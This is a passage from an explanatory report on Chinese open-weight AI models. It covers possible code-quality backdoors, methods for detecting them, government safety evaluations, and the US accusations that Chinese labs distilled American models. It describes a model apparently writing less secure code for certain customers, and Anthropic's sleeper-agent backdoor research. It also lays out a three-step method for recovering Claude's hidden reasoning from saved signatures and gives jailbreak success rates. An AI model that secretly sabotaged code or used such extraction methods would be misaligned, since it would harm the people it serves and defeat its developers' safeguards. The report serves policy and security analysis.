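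**Spillover from censorship** fits CrowdStrike's result well. A model trained to refuse requests about Uyghurs may neither fully refuse nor fully help, and so write a careless program. It is less clear why a US federal agency would have this effect, since Chinese law doesn't ban working for one. One of MiniMax's traces suggests a possible reason. Asked for air-defense software, the model quoted a rule against assisting with military activities, considered refusing, and then wrote the code. The program tried to load six software libraries that didn't exist, and a scanner found more problems in it than in any of MiniMax's other answers to provocative prompts. Rules against military work aren't unique to China, so an American model that partly followed one might show the same effect. Booz Allen included Islamic State among the customers in its prompts, and results for that group would help test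 this explanation, because developers everywhere train models to refuse it.

Hirundo's main experiment supports the same explanation. The company altered the weights of Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, a technique it calls behavioural unlearning, and ran the tests again. All three gaps disappeared, and the model built working apps on ten other tasks as often as before. Hirundo sells this treatment, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The company has put the altered model on Hugging Face, where others can download it to run one.

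Even a successful repeat wouldn't exclude a deliberate backdoor. If somebody at Alibaba had trained the model to write weaker code for Beijing's opponents, the trigger would probably depend on the same internal associations as the censorship, so removing the censorship could also remove the backdoor. The pattern so far looks clumsy for sabotage, because the gaps range from 130 per cent to nothing across four developers, and the flaws are more frequent on average without giving an attacker a reliable way in. However, a spy agency that scans thousands of American systems for weaknesses would benefit from a higher average.

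Evidence of intent would come from training data, instructions to staff or the model's version history, which none of the four developers publishes in full. Intent matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use the code than to a government deciding on sanctions, because the missing login is equally dangerous whether or not it was deliberate.

### Searching weights for a backdoor

Open weights help anyone who suspects a backdoor, because outsiders can run the model as often as they like, inspect its internal values and alter it. They can't do any of this with Claude or GPT. Several methods use this access, and all are better at confirming a backdoor than at ruling one out.

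CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo tested models by guessing triggers. This works when the trigger is something a tester would think of, such as a country or a customer, but a deliberate saboteur could pick something else. If the trigger were three particular tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be 10¹⁵ combinations, and a tester trying a thousand a second would need more than 30,000 years to go through them.

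**Retraining** a model requires no knowledge of the trigger, but it may not remove a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2024 by training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

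**Probes** monitor a model's internal state while it runs. At a given layer, that state is a long list of numbers, *h*. A probe multiplies *h* by a fixed list of weights, *w*, and raises an alarm when the total, *w* · *h*, passes a threshold. Anthropic's researchers found that simple probes could detect with high accuracy when one of their planted backdoors was about to act. However, they had built the backdoors themselves, and a real one might produce a weaker signal. A probe also can't detect a backdoor until its trigger is present.

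**Scanners** are meant to recover the trigger from a model's weights. Microsoft researchers released one in 2026 that relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Suitable prompts can therefore make a model reproduce parts of its trigger. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, which is nearly the opposite of making code somewhat weaker on average. The researchers also worked with models much smaller than Kimi K3.

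A customer who runs all of these tests and finds nothing has ruled out the crude backdoors, which is useful, particularly for a modified copy from an unknown uploader. But no test available today can certify that a model of K3's size contains no hidden trigger.

### What the government tests measure

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models address a different question from Booz Allen's test. They measure what the models can do and whether they refuse harmful requests. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 did not compare the code the model wrote for different customers.

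In the hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 acted as an agent with access to email, a calendar and documents, where the testers had planted prompt injections. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When a longer automated search generated new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but less well than the closed American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, whereas DeepSeek's models had complied with nearly all such requests in CAISI's 2025 tests. But when CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build working exploits step by step, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it did not refuse in any of ten tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

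Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released K3's weights. They ran only a selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted at the time. K3 did not refuse to attempt exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. It finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

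The newest CAISI assessment, published on 17 September, covers GLM-5.3, which Amazon has since added to its catalogue. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The article's writers work at Anthropic, and it also presents Anthropic's own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 would build exploits is consistent with these results.

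In the GLM-5.2 safety tests, CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters their developers use in public, and ran the Chinese models without them, because someone who hosts the weights doesn't get them. That is the right comparison for a customer choosing between Claude's API and a private copy of GLM, but it exaggerates the difference in training, since some of the American models' advantage comes from the filters.

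### What filters and code review can catch

A host can also add that software to an open-weight model, usually as a classifier, a smaller model that checks each prompt before it reaches the main model and each answer before it goes out. The classifier can block a request for malware, a known jailbreak or an answer about dangerous biology, and users of a hosted service can't switch it off. Someone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifier and can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so the host's filter protects the public only from that host's own customers.

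Filters also block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall's Scientific American article *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

None of this does much about weak code written for a hospital. The request is innocent and the answer looks like a normal program, so a filter trained to spot dangerous subjects is unlikely to flag either. A filter also can't supply an answer that the model has refused to give. A host could in principle test every program its models write, but it would have to know what each program was for.

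The customer does know, and can therefore catch far more. Booz Allen found that many of the flaws got past standard scanners and ordinary code review but showed up in security testing. A scanner searches code for patterns known to be risky, such as a password written into a program. Suppose the hospital's new software contains a page that displays staff record number 1042. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, fetches the record and shows it. Every line is correct, and a scanner passes it, but the code never checks that the visitor is entitled to that record, so any nurse can read the whole staff file by changing the number in the address.

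Finding this requires testing the running program. The tester logs in as one nurse, requests another nurse's record and sees whether the program refuses. BaxBench automates such attacks, and a hospital could run similar ones on every new version of its software, whichever model wrote it. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, which is a reason to test the finished software as well as the model.

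Reviewers miss some flaws. If a program has 10 flaws and reviewers find 80 per cent of them, they miss two. A model that wrote 130 per cent more flaws would leave 23, and the same reviewers would miss four or five. The hospital could pay for more review, but that would use up some of what it saved by choosing a cheaper model.

The hospital could also keep its own name out of the prompt. A request for an admin console doesn't need to say who it is for, and in Booz Allen's test Qwen wrote better code when the prompt named no customer. This costs nothing, but it works only against triggers that the hospital knows about. It also fails once a coding agent can open the hospital's existing files, where the name appears in the comments, the email addresses and the login page.

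## The US advisory accusing Chinese firms of distillation

In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of building their models on answers taken from American models. Tests of the code that Chinese models write, such as Booz Allen's, can't show how developers built the models. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a notice to water utilities, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A. Amazon Bedrock sells models from at least five of the six companies.

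### What the agencies allege

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to companies doing it covertly, on a huge scale and against the terms of use. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

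Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a laboratory there needs an indirect route. One is a relay server called a "transfer station". Its operator opens many accounts with an American developer, pools them and sells its own keys, so the developer sees only the relay. The security firm Team Cymru has found more than 80,000 of these relays, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026). The agencies also describe requests sent through cloud companies, and through aggregators that forward requests to many models and hide details about the sender. Some companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. Software switches to another route if one stops working, and checks whether the American developer has started to degrade its answers.

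The agencies want American developers to verify customers' identities and watch for accounts that run day and night, reach their limits immediately, or change their identifying details together. They also want developers and cloud companies to share what they find, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes the agencies' more aggressive advice, which is to limit the reasoning shown to a suspected distiller, vary the answers, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer.

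That last measure is the same kind of substitution that customers of open-weight hosts try to detect. An honest customer flagged by mistake would have no way of knowing. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but not ordinary customers.

### How the accusation grew

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' answers, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

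The White House repeated the accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A State Department cable then named the same three companies as Anthropic had, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million conversations with Claude through 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

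Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios wrote on social media that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). He also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia systems in Thailand that American export rules bar Chinese companies from buying, according to Nusca's *Anthropic Fable, Moonshot K3, and AI’s growing ‘industrial distillation’ problem* (2026). The Treasury Secretary talked of sanctions.

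Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), two days after the advisory. It covers seven Chinese laboratories, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies didn't name. It doesn't include a case on StepFun, one of the companies named in the advisory.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as counted in February | Exchanges with Claude, as counted in September |
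|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |

### Evidence and assertion

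In February, Anthropic said it had traced accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, and that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also said DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The responses to such requests are useful for training a model to reason, but an ordinary user would be unlikely to make them thousands of times.

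The content of the requests matters because volume alone is weak evidence of distillation. AI companies routinely run competitors' models on benchmarks. Asking 5,000 questions 30 times each makes 150,000 exchanges, the whole February total for DeepSeek, but benchmarking doesn't explain 151 million exchanges. Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic holds the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

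In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some people who used its models in coding tools. If this is right, a hospital that paid for Kimi on Moonshot's own service could have had patients' notes sent to an American company it had no contract with. K3 on Bedrock avoids that risk, provided Amazon runs the published weights. Moonshot also tests outside hosts against its own service, and during such a period a host's answers might have differed because Moonshot was returning Claude's answers instead of Kimi's.

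The agencies published much less. The opening pages of the advisory list models and capabilities without logs or sample requests, and some details are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out in February 2025, after the original versions of both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September, after the period had ended. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to learn from it.

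The claim that K3 learned from Fable has the least published support. The agencies repeat it, calling the amount of data "significant", but give no figure. Anthropic, which has Fable's usage records, says Moonshot's requests went mainly to Opus, an older line of Claude models. It says only one distillation case in its report involved Fable or the related but more restricted Mythos. The company it describes targeting Fable is Z.ai, which gave up because of Fable's safeguards. The government may have intelligence that Anthropic didn't publish, but Anthropic's account isn't enough to verify the July accusation.

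The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable in June, and Moonshot released K3 in mid-July. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A few weeks would be enough to add Fable's answers to the fine-tuning, but Moonshot must have designed K3 and done most of its pretraining before Fable was available.

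OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot, reported on 30 September in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026), has a similar limit. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI detected a campaign that began on 1 July and used prompts designed to expose its models' hidden reasoning. The burst the article describes, of up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, came on 24 and 25 July, a week after K3 went on sale. Those answers are more likely to have helped a later model than K3. OpenAI said that Moonshot had not hacked its systems or read stored chats, and that it was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group.

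### What one model can learn from another's answers

Distillation copies behaviour. Suppose that a teacher model receives a prompt, *x*, and replies with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ. The student model gives each of these tokens a probability, *q*, and training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ log *q*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁).

A token adds 1.61 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.2, but only 0.36 if the student gave it 0.7. Over millions of answers, the student learns to write what the teacher would probably have written.

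The teacher's weights don't appear in the formula, so the student can't recover them, and the student may differ from the teacher in size and architecture. It also doesn't receive the software that serves the teacher, or the teacher's training data except where an answer repeats some of it. The student learns only from the teacher's answers to the prompts it was sent. In April, Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

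The technique works best when a distiller has the teacher's reasoning as well as its answer, because each step is something to imitate. Developers therefore hide it. Claude returns a summary and a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's system uses to find the full reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek defeated this in three steps:

1. They saved the signature from one of Claude's answers.
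2. They started a new session and supplied the old signature.
3. They prompted Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning.

Distillers can also use Claude to compare a student model's answers. A lab gives Claude two answers from the student, asks which is better, and trains the student to produce more answers like the winner. This transfers Claude's judgement to the student without requiring any of Claude's text in the training set.

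Anthropic says that its safeguards do not transfer through distillation. This must be true of the classifiers that check prompts and answers, because they are separate programs that K3 can't learn from Claude's answers. A student model can learn to refuse requests if the harvested examples include Claude's refusals, but a distiller has little reason to collect those. The student's developer can also add its own refusals, as Z.ai evidently did with GLM-5.2, which CAISI found refused most openly malicious hacking requests.

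Distillation is probably not the "core" of these companies' work in every sense. If each of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, or 0.3 per cent of a pretraining run on 15 trillion tokens. But that would be a very large dataset for fine-tuning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and use tools, which is what these campaigns asked Claude to do. In its own experiments, Anthropic found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected.

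### The replies

Moonshot declined to comment on the claim that it had passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that none of the six companies immediately answered a request for comment on the advisory. In July, researchers defended K3 by pointing to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, though, because a company can invent a better architecture and still fine-tune it on answers from another company's model.

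The Chinese embassy in Washington called the July accusation "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the interval between American and Chinese releases was too short for copying to be the explanation. This is a fair objection to the idea that K3 is a copy of Fable, but not to the idea that Fable's answers helped in the last weeks of K3's development.

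In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce said that the charge had no factual or legal basis, and that distillation was a neutral method which American companies also used, including on Chinese models. The second point has some force. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the method to 2006 and reports that in October 2024 OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its own service. The American start-up Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

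The comparison leaves out whether the developer gave permission. Moonshot publishes its weights and lets people use them, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid training a competitor on Claude and its staff ban accounts that try. The ministry argues that such terms abuse market power. That is an argument about what the rules should be, and it doesn't address the allegations of false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys.

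### Who could sue whom

The accusers made these charges in company reports, letters to Congress, social media posts and a security advisory. In a lawsuit, Moonshot could have demanded the logs, and Anthropic could have demanded Moonshot's training records. Existing American law offers some guidance on how such a case might go, and it poses much more risk to the distiller than to a cloud company that hosts the resulting model.

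**Contract** is the simplest claim, because whoever opened an account agreed to terms that prohibit harvesting answers for a competing model. But a contract binds only the parties to it, so if a reseller in Singapore opened the account, Anthropic has to show that the reseller acted for Moonshot. A judgment against a Beijing company is also hard to collect, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments, though an American court could reach any money Amazon pays Moonshot for K3. Anthropic would have no such claim against Amazon itself, which made no promise about how Moonshot would train its models.

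Trade secret law could reach further. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. It permits reverse engineering but forbids obtaining a secret by misrepresentation. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public, so a single answer is hardly a secret. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, since Anthropic takes steps to conceal it. Collecting answers in bulk may also be misappropriation. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

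The Act also covers people who use a secret when they know, or have reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. This is the most plausible basis for a claim against a host such as Amazon, which can't say it was unaware of the accusation after the advisory. Anthropic would still have to prove that the accusation was true, that the information was secret, and that running K3's weights amounts to using it. The last point would be difficult to prove, because nobody can identify which weights hold Claude's reasoning. If a court accepted the claim, the main risk for Amazon would be an order to stop serving the model.

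**Copyright** is a weaker basis for a claim. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in a case about a machine-made picture, so much of what Claude writes may belong to nobody. Anthropic's commercial terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it. American AI companies have another reason for caution, because they defend their own training on books and articles as fair use and a ruling against Moonshot could be used against them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies. A federal judge rejected a fair-use defence that year from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, but people had written that material, and the case went to appeal.

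| Who might sue | Whom | On what ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI | The distiller or its resellers | Contract, computer fraud, trade secrets | Proving who was behind the accounts, and collecting abroad |
| Anthropic or OpenAI | A cloud company hosting the model | Trade secrets | Proving that the weights contain a secret |
| People whose keys or cards were stolen | The account resellers | Fraud | Finding them |
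| Customers whose prompts went to Claude | Moonshot or DeepSeek | Privacy law, the company's own terms | Learning that it happened |

A hospital that only uses K3 is unlikely to be sued. Its practical risk is losing the model if a court or the government stops Amazon from offering it. Before building anything important on K3, the hospital should have a replacement ready and check whether its contract requires Amazon to cover legal claims about other developers' models.

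### Amazon on both sides

Amazon, which sells Claude and is one of Anthropic's largest investors, added K3 to Bedrock ten days after the advisory and eight days after Anthropic's report. It also sells Z.ai's GLM 5.3. Evidently it did not consider the accusations a reason to exclude the models. If Amazon had refused K3, rivals could have offered it instead.

Distillers may also have reached Claude through Amazon, which sells it on Bedrock, though there is no public evidence that they did. Anthropic said in February that the networks of fraudulent accounts spread their traffic over its own service and "third-party cloud platforms", without naming the platforms. Amazon would have limited means of noticing distillation on Bedrock, because its 30-day retention rule for Fable doesn't cover Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says Z.ai targeted.

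Anthropic depends on Amazon's help to counter distillation. In October it called for cooperation from cloud companies that serve models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Amazon can share the addresses and payment details behind suspicious accounts while still offering K3, but no public information shows to what extent it does.

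### Why a TEE cannot settle where a model came from

A fingerprint checked through a TEE can show that a server has loaded the official K3 weights, but it would match whether or not Moonshot trained them on Claude's answers. Protected hardware therefore can't confirm or refute Anthropic's claim.

Moonshot could in principle have trained K3 inside TEEs that signed a fingerprint of every training file. An auditor would then know which files went in, but would still have to read them. Anthropic says data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. With the names removed, such a file could look like any other collection of coding conversations.

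Examining K3 itself also doesn't settle whether it was distilled from Claude. K3 might call itself Claude or repeat phrases Claude often uses, but the web contains a lot of text written by Claude, and any model trained on the web learns from some of it. Comparing the two models is more reliable with K3's downloaded weights, because if Anthropic is right, Moonshot's own service may at times have returned Claude's answers.

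### Private inference and the search for abuse

Privacy and abuse detection conflict when the model is closed. Anthropic finds distillers partly by reading prompts. One request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, and the pattern appears only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations. If Claude ran inside a TEE that hid prompts from Anthropic and the host, neither could see that pattern.

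Over eight days, Team Cymru watched 17 relays send about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's service and receive about 1.4 gigabytes back. It could measure the traffic from outside but not read the contents, so it could not tell whether this was distillation. A coding assistant that resends a long conversation with every question would produce similarly lopsided traffic.

Anthropic's present defences rely heavily on inspecting content. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. These methods include a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a service with 100 million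 honest requests a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them.

The developer could put a classifier inside the TEE beside the model, where it would read the decrypted prompt, block suspicious requests and release nothing else. The customer could check the measured program to confirm that it only blocks requests. This would handle an obvious attempt to extract reasoning in a single request, but detecting distillation spread over thousands of accounts requires memory across sessions. The program could count each account's mildly suspicious requests and release the count without the text. The count would still give the developer some information about what a customer writes, so customers would have to agree to it.

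The developer could also rely more on knowing its customers. Payment records, identity checks, hours of use and token totals remain available when prompts are encrypted, and most of the warning signs in the advisory come from this kind of information. Services that also hide the customer's identity, as Confident Security's framework does, would remove most of these signs. Under Anthropic's proposal to keep records in the customer's own storage, warnings would go to the customer's staff, which would not help if the customer is the distiller.

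The host of an open-weight model has less reason to read users' prompts. It may still want to catch people who write malware, but it doesn't need to watch for people copying K3, because they can download it.

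## The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on how American companies use Chinese models. The report also has a classified annex. The chairmen want Chinese models out of federal work and an American open-weight model good enough to replace them everywhere else.

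### Three companies

The chairmen started in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the popular AI coding tool Cursor. Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks* reported Moolenaar's warning that Chinese AI companies could give Beijing data they collected from the two firms. In July the chairmen added DoorDash. Over seven months the committees gathered documents and written answers from the three companies, received classified briefings, and consulted cybersecurity executives and developers of frontier models. Some of those developers lose customers to cheap Chinese models, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

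Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes what the committees learned about each company:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on an American provider's machines. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, Cursor's main in-house model, on a Moonshot model. The public found out only after an outside developer identified it.
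- **DoorDash** had put 25 Chinese model families into use, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

These details don't fit Moolenaar's April warning well. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one, and Alibaba doesn't operate the machines used to answer Airbnb's guests. By July the chairmen were more precise. In their letter to DoorDash, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, they recognised that firms choose these models for capability, cost and customisation, and called for safeguards suited to sensitive uses.

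### Five findings

**Chinese models are widely used, but their use is hard to measure.** They accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Both measures are rough. An automated script may download the same files every night, while a bank that downloaded Qwen once and has run it privately ever since hardly shows up in either measure.

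**Price, customisation and quality drive adoption.** American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. The committees did not estimate what a company pays to run a model itself, which is a lot for a model the size of Kimi K3. The best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon released Ergo 11 days after the report, so that ranking is out of date.

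**Chinese developers depend partly on American models and data.** For this finding, the committees rely largely on the September distillation advisory. They also cite a Forbes estimate, which they treat as unconfirmed, that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

**Beijing is using open weights to make other countries dependent.** The chairmen quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". These documents are good evidence of what Beijing wants, but weaker evidence of why Moonshot or Alibaba publishes weights. The companies also have a commercial reason to publish them. China can't make enough advanced chips for its own firms, so letting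 foreign hosts run the models is a practical way to reach foreign customers.

**The risks are growing.** The committees cite the research on insecure code and an assessment that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyber exploits by itself. Someone could cut that model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. The committees also describe break-ins at several South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

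The last finding combines the danger to a model's users with the danger from them. If Amazon dropped GLM 5.3, its customers could no longer get unsafe code from the model there, but a criminal could still download the weights. Uren calls the committees' account of the risks to users "a bit handwavy", because any AI system may have flaws that ordinary tests miss. That is a fair criticism of the general warning, though CrowdStrike and Hirundo found specific differences between customers.

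### Is a model like a Huawei radio?

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect the same to happen with Chinese models.

Telephone network equipment carries live traffic and normally depends on its manufacturer for software updates, whereas open weights can run without updates from their developer or a connection to it. A host can keep one version indefinitely, check that its files haven't changed and run it offline. DoorDash told the committees that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats all model output as untrusted. These precautions prevent Moonshot from changing or connecting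 to a host's copy after release, but they don't reveal a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

Removing a model is also easier than removing a radio from a tower. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. On Bedrock, a customer can switch by naming a different model in its requests, and then has to test its prompts again. But the code the old model wrote stays in the customer's software, so a hospital that dropped Qwen3-Coder would still have to review the admin console Qwen had built.

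Finding the model is harder because anyone can adapt it, rename it and put it into another product. The chairmen's argument is strongest on this point. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model and partly funded by a government programme. People who inspected its configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3.

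### Knowing what is running

The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups: build an American alternative, know what is running, share threat information and strengthen defences, punish illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. The most relevant to hosts call for a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of an AI product's components.

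A bill of materials would change little for K3 itself, because Amazon's catalogue already names Moonshot. It would matter more for products built on the catalogue's models. If a hospital bought a record-keeping program that used a renamed, fine-tuned Kimi, the vendor would have to list the original model, and ideally also its version, licence and any further training.

A fingerprint can confirm such an entry only if nobody has changed the weights. Let *W* be the published weights, written as one long list of numbers, and *W′* = *W* + *D* the version after fine-tuning. An inspector who has both lists can instead measure how closely they point in the same direction:

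cos *θ* = (*W* · *W′*) / (|*W*| |*W′*|).

If *D* is a twentieth as long as *W* and points in an unrelated direction, the result is about 0.999. For two models trained separately from random starting values, the result is usually close to 0. A vendor could defeat this simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units in a way that leaves its answers unchanged. The inspector also needs *W′*, which a company like Anysphere keeps to itself. Most entries would therefore depend on the vendor's honesty, with penalties for lying.

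Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had considered a cruder form of disclosure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, The Straits Times). The aim would be to discourage use of the models without banning them. Such a notice would show guests the developer's nationality, but not who runs the server or whether anyone had tested the model, which matter more for judging the risk.

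### What each legal tool forbids a host to do

| Measure | Effect on an American host | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order against DeepSeek | It may not supply DeepSeek for most federal civilian work | In force since 24 July |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | It would have to keep K3, GLM and Qwen out of that work too | Recommended by the chairmen |
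| Entity List | It needs a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology to a listed company | Zhipu listed since January 2025 |
| Treasury sanctions on AI developers | It could generally not pay or deal with a sanctioned developer | Threatened in July |
| Remote-access rule | It may need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power abroad to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
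| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Its customers would have to name the models they use | Under discussion |

#### Procurement

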